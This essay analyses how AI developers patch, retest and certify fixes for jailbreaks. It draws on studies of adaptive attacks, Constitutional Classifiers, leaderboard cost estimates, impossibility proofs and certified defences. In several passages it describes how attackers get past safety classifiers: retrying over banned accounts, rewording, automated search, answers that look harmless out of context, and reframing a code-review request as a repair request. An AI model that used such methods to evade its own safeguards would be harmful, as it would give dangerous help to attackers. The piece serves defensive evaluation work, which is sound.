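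Bans have the same weakness. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success, and each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a ban. An attacker with a single account has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of finishing a five-step task before being banned. An attacker who can carry finished steps over to new accounts will finish after an average of about 25 bans.

Retrying doesn't help if the technique never works for one step of a harmful task. Anthropic observes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step. A narrow one can leave a step uncovered, though the attacker may be able to complete that step with another tool or ordinary skill.

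### "Unreliable, therefore minor"

A bypass that rarely works can still matter a lot. It can be dismissed only if the attacker will probably fail, the attacker can't keep trying, and an occasional success does little harm. An unreliable bypass may meet none of these conditions.

The attacker's chance of failing depends on the goal and on how the remaining successes are spread across wordings. Anthropic's claim that it blocks the Amazon technique in "over 99% of cases" could be true of a classifier that misses one wording in a hundred every time. Someone who kept changing the wording would probably find it. Anthropic's better argument is that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, even a thousand tries wouldn't produce a useful answer.

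An attacker's ability to keep trying depends mostly on the service. The same technique with the same success rate is more dangerous on a service that doesn't monitor its users, and bans can't stop someone who has downloaded an open model. It also matters whether a person or a program does the retrying. Anthropic proposed a lower severity score for jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries. Skilled prompting takes human effort, but a program can run the retries unattended.

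The harm an occasional success does depends on what the attacker wants. If someone wants a model to write thousands of different scam messages, blocking 99% of the requests prevents most of the harm. But an attacker looking for a serious flaw in widely used software needs to find it only once, and can then exploit it without the model. Anthropic's draft severity scale makes an exception for this case, allowing a higher rating when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique that produced it is "narrow or unreliable".

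When one success is enough, the developer also has to consider how many people might try. In the competition CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Suppose 100 attackers want the same dangerous answer, and each uses one account to keep trying until they succeed or are banned. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each blocked attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, each attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

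To bring that 86% down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the success rate to about one in 39,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 117,000 attempts with no successes. If better monitoring raised the chance of a ban from 5% to 50% per blocked attempt, a success rate of about one in 3,900 would be low enough, provided the attackers couldn't open new accounts.

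## Blocking a reported technique and resisting new ones

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can change it instead of retrying it. Thousands of failed attempts in a developer's tests can show that the reported attack now almost never succeeds, but they are no evidence about the version the attacker writes next.

Developers can respond to a jailbreak report with a targeted patch, which blocks the reported technique, or try to build a robust safeguard, which also holds against techniques they haven't seen. A patch is much easier to make, but it doesn't show that the model resists other techniques.

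### How developers make a targeted patch

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, described patching as an alternative to searching for a perfect defence. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of release, so the researchers argued that developers should get better at spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. A developer who follows their most successful method would make a patch in five steps:

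1. Collect the attack. The developer needs at least one prompt that worked, either from an outside report or from monitoring.
2. Generate variants. A classifier that learns from a single prompt may recognise little else. Peng and colleagues had a language model summarise the strategy behind the example, then write about 1,000 imitations spread across different harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on the original attack, the imitations and a supply of harmless requests.
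4. Check false positives. Peng and colleagues adjusted the classifier's blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before the patch.
5. Deploy the new classifier and test it again in the live system.

The last test matters because a classifier can work while the software around it fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tester who seemed to have found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's system. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

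Developers also retrain classifiers to make them less strict. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, then checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful requests. An update like this could reopen a jailbreak that an earlier patch had closed. A developer can check for this by keeping every reported attack and its variants and rerunning them after each retraining. *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly recommends turning jailbreaks into reusable templates for future tests.

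### Four ways to retest a patch

A tester can rerun the reported prompt, reword it, use the same technique for other harmful goals, or let someone attack the patched system by any method. Each retest supports a different claim.

| What the tester tries | What a pass shows | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt from the report | The system now blocks that text | The same attack with a few words changed |
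| Held-out variants, which nobody used in building the patch | The patch covers more than its training examples | Kinds of rewording that the test didn't include |
| The same technique on other harmful goals | The patch blocks the technique on more than one topic | A different technique |
| Whatever an adaptive attacker comes up with after studying the patched system | This attacker failed with the time, money and access available | An attack by someone more skilled or more persistent |

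Testing the exact prompt is useful mainly for revealing a failed patch. If the prompt still gets through as often as before, the patch has done nothing. Blocking it is weak evidence of a broader fix, because a classifier could do so by memorising the prompt. Companies often block at least the exact prompt. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because it expects companies to have patched the widely shared versions. The underlying idea often still works in a new form.

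Held-out variants are a fairer test if someone else writes them and the people building the patch never see them. When one language model writes both the training examples and the test variants, the two sets may share phrasing that a real attacker wouldn't use. Even 299 failed attempts with independently chosen variants support a 1% limit on the attack's success rate only for variants similar to those tested.

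To test other goals, the tester keeps the technique but changes the request. For the Fable 5 bypass, the tester could apply the same technique to other code, especially code with flaws that weaker models miss, and to other kinds of security work. A patch that blocks the technique only for the code in the Amazon report would fail this test.

The formulas for sample size do not apply to an adaptive attacker, who chooses each prompt based on the results of earlier ones, because the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample. Suppose an attacker fails 999 times and succeeds on the thousandth try. The observed success rate is 0.1%, but the final prompt might work every time it is reused. It therefore makes more sense to report the attacker's effort, in hours, queries or money, than a success rate.

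### How far patches generalise

Peng and colleagues tested patches against six kinds of jailbreak on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. The developer's side saw just one successful example of each kind. The researchers then tried the same strategies on new harmful requests, and altered versions on another set of requests.

The best patch cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold for the strategies it was built from and more than 15-fold for altered versions of them. It was therefore less effective against a changed strategy than against a changed goal, probably because the 1,000 imitations covered many goals but stayed close to the style of the example.

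Much of the retrained classifier's improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both tests, it let through about 12% of attacks without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000 per strategy. A simpler patch, which searched requests for telltale text patterns, also did well on the original strategies, but its effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on the altered ones.

These results are probably close to the best case for a patch. The researchers had chosen the altered strategies in advance, so nobody was searching the patched classifier for gaps. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer makes patches may be able to design attacks around the method. The false-positive results may also be better than a developer would see in practice, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same public collection of chats as those in the training data. The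 researchers think this partly explains why refusals rose so little.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did study them. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to hijack a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

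In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising prompts to write the next batch. The researchers chose whichever type of search seemed most likely to beat each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, one automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

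Three of the defences, much like a patch, trained a model on known attacks in the hope that it would also resist new ones. Attacks from a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded against one of the three 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. A jailbreak search succeeded against another in 100% of cases. Separate filters did little better. The adaptive attack got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

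Some commercial safeguards may be stronger than the filters tested. The automated attack had access to each filter's confidence score, which shows an attacker whether a failed prompt came close, but a company can keep that score private. Most of the filters were also small models, and attackers did not risk having their accounts banned. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all and deliberately set aside how many resources that would take. They still consider filters a useful part of a larger defence because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

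Strong classifiers aren't immune to automated search either. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes such searches as expensive to run but potentially very effective against the best-defended models. Its examples include a 2026 method from Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute and his colleagues.

### Redesigning the safeguard

When several attacks exploit the same weakness, a developer can redesign the safeguard instead of blocking each attack. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, and that work also shows how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on how many harmless requests it is allowed to block.

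Sharma and colleagues first wrote rules, which they called a constitution, for what the system should and shouldn't allow. They used language models to turn the rules into training examples for two classifiers, one to check requests and one to check answers. Anthropic then invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a technique that could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

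The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product. A more practical version, focused on chemical weapons, used a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing. This is the version that cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% on a set of attempts that included new techniques.

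The prototype classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack but placed a very heavy burden on users. The practical version placed little burden on users, but the researchers tested it on a fixed set of attempts. People sometimes combine these results and wrongly claim that the same classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack with little burden on users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. Attackers found universal jailbreaks in the first-generation system it tested, which refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Four techniques got the system to answer all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They took an average of 27 hours' work each.

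Many of the new attacks fell into two classes, both of which exploited classifiers that checked requests and answers separately. An answer could look harmless by itself even though its meaning was clear next to the request. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, rather than training the old ones to block examples of the attacks. This makes a whole class of disguises harder to use, including ones nobody has reported.

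The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing, so the next version screened everything with a classifier that used less computing and sent only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The final version does the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the model as it writes. The table shows the number of serious weaknesses, meaning techniques that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

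| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version had the lowest rate of weaknesses per query, about a quarter of the first generation's. But the counts are small, and a difference at least this favourable to the final version would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally vulnerable. The evidence is stronger for the three redesigned systems together, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. A result that good would occur only about 4% of the time if the redesign had made no difference. Both percentages are rough, because one attacker's queries aren't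 independent and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty between rounds. The reduction in computing is much clearer than the reduction in weaknesses.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak of the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious weakness they found took 30 hours. The bounty hunters had also found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme then found several, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's result could likewise depend on who tested it.

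### Measuring the cost of an attack

If a skilled attacker can eventually break almost any safeguard, it is more useful to ask how much effort the attack takes. A safeguard that takes an expert a month to break will stop many people who could break one that takes an expert an afternoon.

FAR.AI estimated this cost in dollars for four leading models in July 2026. It collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

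Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI ran the attacks that passed both rounds on the full set of 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of these in one or more domains.

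| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5. The expert's success rates in each domain closely followed those of the random attacks, so cheap automated testing was enough to find where the two weaker models were vulnerable.

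Better protection in one domain didn't always extend to the others. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. This is a good reason to check each domain separately, though it isn't a clean test of a patch, because the developer may have changed much else between the two models.

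FAR.AI measured cost in two ways. The simpler one divides the money spent on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more realistic one imagines an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak, tests each candidate on a few requests, and runs a longer test only on those that look promising. The expected cost is then roughly

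$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried before a success}$$

The calculation also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are less of a weakness than ten different ideas. By this measure, a universal jailbreak in a given domain costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

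FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200 in every domain, and gives the same bound for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The bound comes from the rule of three, which says that if none of $N$ candidates works, an attacker should expect, at 95% confidence, to test at least $N/3$ such candidates to find one that does. It therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and would have been about ten times as high with ten times as many failed candidates. A model that costs $15,000 to break and one that costs $15 million could both be listed as "more than $14,200".

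A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the attacks on the first-generation classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Developers can't count on this loss, because *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

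### Why the leaderboard is a floor

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If a model fails, it is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already know how to stop. A model that passes has resisted 1,500 attacks, but the test would miss several kinds of attack.

FAR.AI's biggest omission was adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's answers. It used only fixed prompts, some with a scripted follow-up message, because running adaptive searches across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. It also tested the models only in chat, without the tools an AI agent can use.

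The three-round design also filters out narrow jailbreaks. An attack that always works for one type of cyber request but never for any other would probably fail the first round. The Fable 5 bypass that led to the export controls was narrow, so a clean leaderboard result is no evidence about bypasses of that kind.

The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers found in a sample of answers. If they miss the same share everywhere, an attack that really works on 80% of requests would score about 61% and wouldn't count as universal. The successes in that sample all came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so the miss rate could differ for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

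Less than a week after FAR.AI announced the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard. The essay doesn't describe the technique, which could have come from an adaptive search or from a fixed prompt unlike those in the test. Either would be compatible with the leaderboard's result, which covered only the attacks FAR.AI ran.

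### When a patch is worth making

The best argument for patching is that it quickly blocks known attacks. Once a jailbreak is public, anyone can copy it, and most people who do probably couldn't write a new one. A patch stops them and forces other attackers to spend time on a new version. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that patching can be fast, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support them when attackers make modest changes, but Google has a better case when attackers can study the patched system and keep searching.

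Patching also depends on having time to respond. Peng and colleagues think it works best when each successful attack does little damage, because the developer can then notice and block the attack before the harm adds up. If a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, a patch may come too late.

A developer who trains a safeguard on the reported prompt and retests with the same prompt will almost certainly measure a low attack success rate, but may only have fitted the safeguard to the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. This is a reason to make retests harder by including held-out variants, which will expose a patch that has only memorised its examples.

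Blocking legitimate users by mistake is harder to avoid. Attacks are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and the classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it will block 99 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests. These mistakes also add up across patches. If each patch blocks a different 0.02% of harmless requests, twenty patches will block 0.4%, which is about as much as the practical version of Anthropic's first classifiers added in total.

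The average refusal rate across all users can hide a severe effect on a few. If one user in a thousand is a biologist and a classifier blocks everything biologists ask, the overall refusal rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. In an extreme case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and said it would offer trusted researchers a separate route.

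A developer should therefore check a patch on harmless requests that resemble the attack, as well as on ordinary traffic. For Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier, that means requests to debug and repair code. If programmers lose a lot of useful help and attackers can get around the patch by rewording a request, the patch probably isn't worth keeping. If it blocks most variants and programmers lose little useful help, the developer should deploy it, even though an expert might still beat it. When newly reported attacks keep exploiting the same weakness, the developer should stop adding patches and change the design, as Anthropic did when it started checking answers together with the requests that produced them.

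## What a certificate of remediation could state

After a developer patches a jailbreak, a government or customer may want a certificate that the problem is fixed. "Certified as fixed" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is impossible | A proof, or a design that removes something the attack needs | Other attacks |
| The attack's success rate is below a stated limit | Repeated tests on one version of the system | Untested techniques, and successes too rare to break the limit |
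| The remaining risk is acceptable | An argument about who might attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do | Whether other people would accept the same risk |
| A named body has checked the developer's work | The body's records of what it examined | Whether the fix is good enough |

A fix that leaves a success rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but the attack is still possible. That risk might be acceptable if the attack produces scam emails but not if it produces working exploits. An outside body could confirm the test results without judging whether the risk is acceptable in either case. An official who hears only the word "certified" may think that nobody can repeat the attack, when the tester meant that it failed 299 times in a row.

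### The argument that no fix can be certified

A sceptic can argue that nobody can honestly certify a fix. A model's outputs are random, so no number of failed attempts proves that an attack's success rate is zero. The possible prompts are unlimited, so no test covers them all. Attackers adapt, so tests of past attacks don't show how the model will respond to new ones.

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never produces exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model could in principle write any text in reply to any prompt, though the chance may be far below one in a billion. For such a model on its own, the claim that an attack is impossible is false as well as unproven. A certificate can still state a limit on the attack's success rate, and 299 independent attempts that all fail are enough to support a limit of 1%. A change outside the model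 can sometimes rule out an attack completely. If an attack depends on the model fetching a web page with hidden instructions, it can no longer work once the developer removes the model's web access.

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why a pollster can estimate opinion in a country of 300 million people from a sample of about 1,000. In the same way, 299 failures support a 1% limit whether the attack has ten thousand variants or infinitely many, provided the tester picked variants at random. But nobody has a list of all the variants. Testers can sample only from a set they have defined, so a certificate has to identify that set.

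Adaptation is a more serious problem, because an attacker's next prompt may come from outside the tested set, and a larger sample won't fix that. If a technique worked on fewer than 1% of attempts against one version of a system, that result remains true after someone invents a different technique, but it becomes less useful. This is a good reason to give a certificate an expiry date.

The sceptic is therefore right about claims of impossibility, except in narrow cases like the missing web access. The argument does not rule out a limit on the success rate if that limit applies to a stated set of prompts and one version of the system. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on how quickly attackers adapt and how much harm they can do before the developer responds. None of the three points affects a statement that a named body checked the work, since that is a matter of record.

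### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a mathematical version of the sceptic's argument in the May 2026 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to NIST's 9 June announcement, the article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), proves that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof, which Vassilev (2025) had already posted as a preprint, starts with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy makes some prompts unacceptable, and there are infinitely many of these because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. A "checker", which represents the guardrails, is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

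The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
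3. Write a program that searches through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
4. This program is short. It consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program much shorter than $n$ bits would have output the prompt, contradicting the statement that the checker had just verified. The search therefore never succeeds, and there are true statements that the checker can't verify.

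Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the steps above. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. A filter that refuses every request is a counterexample, because it is a finite guardrail and no prompt gets past it.

The conclusion also requires that the guardrail let acceptable requests through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes this condition in a similar result about programs that AI agents run. It concludes that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. A developer can still block every dangerous program if they accept blocking some harmless ones too.

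A second version of Vassilev's theorem covers real models, which limit the length of a prompt. It assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts, so the developer can't list every unacceptable prompt. This version also doesn't show how an unprovable statement leads to a successful jailbreak. His conclusion may well be right in practice, but the many safeguards attackers have broken are better evidence for it than the theorem is. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, found that some rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply, but still concluded that these results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

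Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit of this kind with a clearer link to safety. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI agent and has to decide whether each one will ever perform a forbidden action. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is a famous unsolved problem. The gatekeeper can run the programs and eventually catch every one that performs the action, but no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program.

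That theorem applies to programs that can run forever, but a chatbot's answer has a maximum length. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can always decide correctly by running the program until the limit. Another option is to admit only programs of a simple, recognisably safe form and reject the rest, including many safe ones. Fable 5's safety margin is a looser version of the same idea.

Pérez-Acle also found that 1.6% of 2.2 million randomly generated programs were unsafe, and that running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all the unsafe ones. But programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper succeeded every time, unless the gatekeeper ran them for the full time limit. A flaw that a skilled attacker can reliably exploit may therefore almost never show up in random tests.

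The existence of a bypass also doesn't indicate how much it costs to find. If Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it applies equally to Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, yet FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to break in every domain except biology. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a bypass. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, and testers can measure progress towards that without proving that no bypass exists.

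### Guarantees against small changes to the text

Some defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes one called "erase-and-check". A safety filter examines the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose an attacker adds 12 tokens to the end of a request that the filter would normally flag. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is certain to reject the prompt. With a limit of 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the proof covers about $10^{90}$ possible endings, which is far too many to test.

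If attackers can scatter tokens through the prompt, the filter has to check every way of erasing them. For a 100-token prompt with up to three scattered tokens, that is 166,751 versions. More checks also give the filter more chances to flag something harmless. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts. The guarantee also covers only requests that the filter flags without the added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request and the filter misses it, erasing tokens from the end is unlikely to help.

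Randomised smoothing takes a different approach. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the filter on each, and goes by the overall verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a version that hides each token with probability $\beta$. If the filter flags a share $p_A$ of the copies of a harmful request, then after an attacker replaces any $d$ tokens it will still flag at least

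$$p_A-(1-\beta^d)$$

of them. The term $\beta^d$ is the probability that all the replaced tokens are hidden, in which case the attacker's copy looks the same as the original.

Suppose the filter flags 99% of the copies, and the system blocks a request if the filter flags at least half. If the system hides 90% of the tokens in each copy, it is certain to block the request even after any six tokens are replaced. If it hides only 50%, the formula can't guarantee a block after even one token is replaced. A useful guarantee therefore requires a filter that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its text.

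Real guarantees are smaller still. Using a version that replaces tokens at random, Chen and colleagues certified a GPT-4o safety filter against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. They also tested defences against a strong attack, which beat most of the non-random ones on nearly every prompt, but models with random defences still refused 62% to 88% of the time. They think the randomness made it harder for the attack to find a working prompt, so the true resistance could be much lower. It lies somewhere in the very wide range between what the proof guarantees and what the attack failed to break.

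Newer work has made some guarantees more realistic, but also more dependent on testing. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly alters characters, came with a proof that assumed an attack always fails once enough characters in the attacker's added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate declines gradually instead. For one attack on a small Llama 2 model, they fitted the curve

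$$\text{success rate} = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

where $k$ is the number of changed characters. The rate falls below 5% at six changes, but on this curve it never falls below 1.3%. Their replacement guarantee uses measured success rates like these, so it holds only for attacks that behave like the ones they tested.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also hide random tokens, and they train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that this cut the success rate of one type of attack on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. But the condition they give for their guarantee appears too lenient. Suppose 60% of the copies lead to a refusal, and half of all copies contain a token that the attacker changed. Their condition treats the refusal as guaranteed, but the attacker might flip the result in every copy with a changed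 token, which could leave only 10% refusing. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives no guarantee in this case. So someone has to check the proof behind a certificate as well as the test results.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a method that can protect any language model, including closed ones, and claims it works against adaptive attacks. Developers of commercial models could therefore try it, but they would still need to know which changes to a prompt the guarantee covers.

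Counting changed tokens or characters is a poor way to measure a change in meaning. "The meeting starts at noon" and "We begin at twelve o'clock" mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "at". "Lock the door" and "Unlock the door" differ by one word and mean the opposite. An attacker who rewords a whole request changes far more than two or six tokens, so these guarantees no longer apply. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to fix code instead of reviewing it, which is a different request rather than a small edit. A proof that covered rewording would need a precise definition of "the same meaning". In practice, another language model would probably have to judge that, and attackers could try to fool it too.

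### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer who can't rule out an attack can still argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers call this kind of written argument a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

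Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* to show how this could work for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. This breaks down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route.
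- The testers are more skilled than those novices, have at least the same resources, and earn large rewards for getting past the safeguards.
- The harmful requests in the test represent what a real attacker would need.
- If the estimated risk rises towards the threshold, the developer will bring it down within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

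The tests measure how much time people need to get harmful requests answered, and a model then converts that time into risk. In an invented example, a harmful project requires 60 answers, and an attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds an average of one day per answer, it takes 80 days. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who finish by a factor of ten. If a known bypass worked less often after a fix, each answer would take longer to get, which would reduce the risk.

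The example also treats rapid patching as a safeguard that the developer should test. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer can create several variants of it and give them to different testers to see how much each tester can do before a patch stops them. This measures how well the developer fixes jailbreaks in general, which may be more informative than a certificate for one patch.

Much of the argument depends on expert judgement, including estimates of how many attackers there would be and how long they would persist. The example calls its risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. The method suits biological projects that take months. It is harder to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause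 harm within days, as someone looking for a single serious software flaw might. For the Fable 5 bypass, a safety case would probably have had to rely more on evidence about what the model's answers enabled people to do.

Even a careful safety case can't determine how much risk is acceptable, because a developer and a government could agree on every estimate and still choose different thresholds. The example also describes a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", because the attackers, the model and its benefits change.

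### What manufacturers certify

Manufacturers routinely sell goods in batches that both sides know may contain some defects. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough defects. The two sides agree in advance on the producer's risk (the chance that a good batch fails) and the consumer's risk (the chance that a bad batch passes).

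The rule that allows one successful attack in 473 attempts could also be used to inspect screws, with the same chances of passing a good batch or a bad one. A pass would not show that every screw is sound, just as it does not show that a jailbreak fix will stop every attempt.

To do the same for a jailbreak, a tester needs an equivalent of the batch. Suppose an independent team writes 5,000 variants of the reported attack, and the tester draws 299 at random and runs each once. If every attempt fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 5,000 would succeed on a single run. This is a precise claim about a known set of prompts, and an auditor could check it.

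A 1% limit protects much less against jailbreaks than against bad screws. A customer gets a defective screw only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for a variant that works and keeps using it. If ten of the 5,000 variants always work, a random sample of 299 has about a 54% chance of missing all ten. The fix would then pass, and anyone who later found one of the ten could jailbreak the model with it every time. The tester can partly make up for this by rerunning any variant that succeeds and by letting a skilled attacker search for others.

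A batch of screws also stays the same after the inspection. A developer who retrains a classifier has, in effect, delivered a new batch.

### A model certificate

A useful certificate could state an upper limit on the jailbreak's success rate and name the tester who confirmed the result, leaving a separate safety case to address whether the risk is acceptable. The certificate below is for a hypothetical fix to a jailbreak that gets a model to find software flaws it should not reveal.

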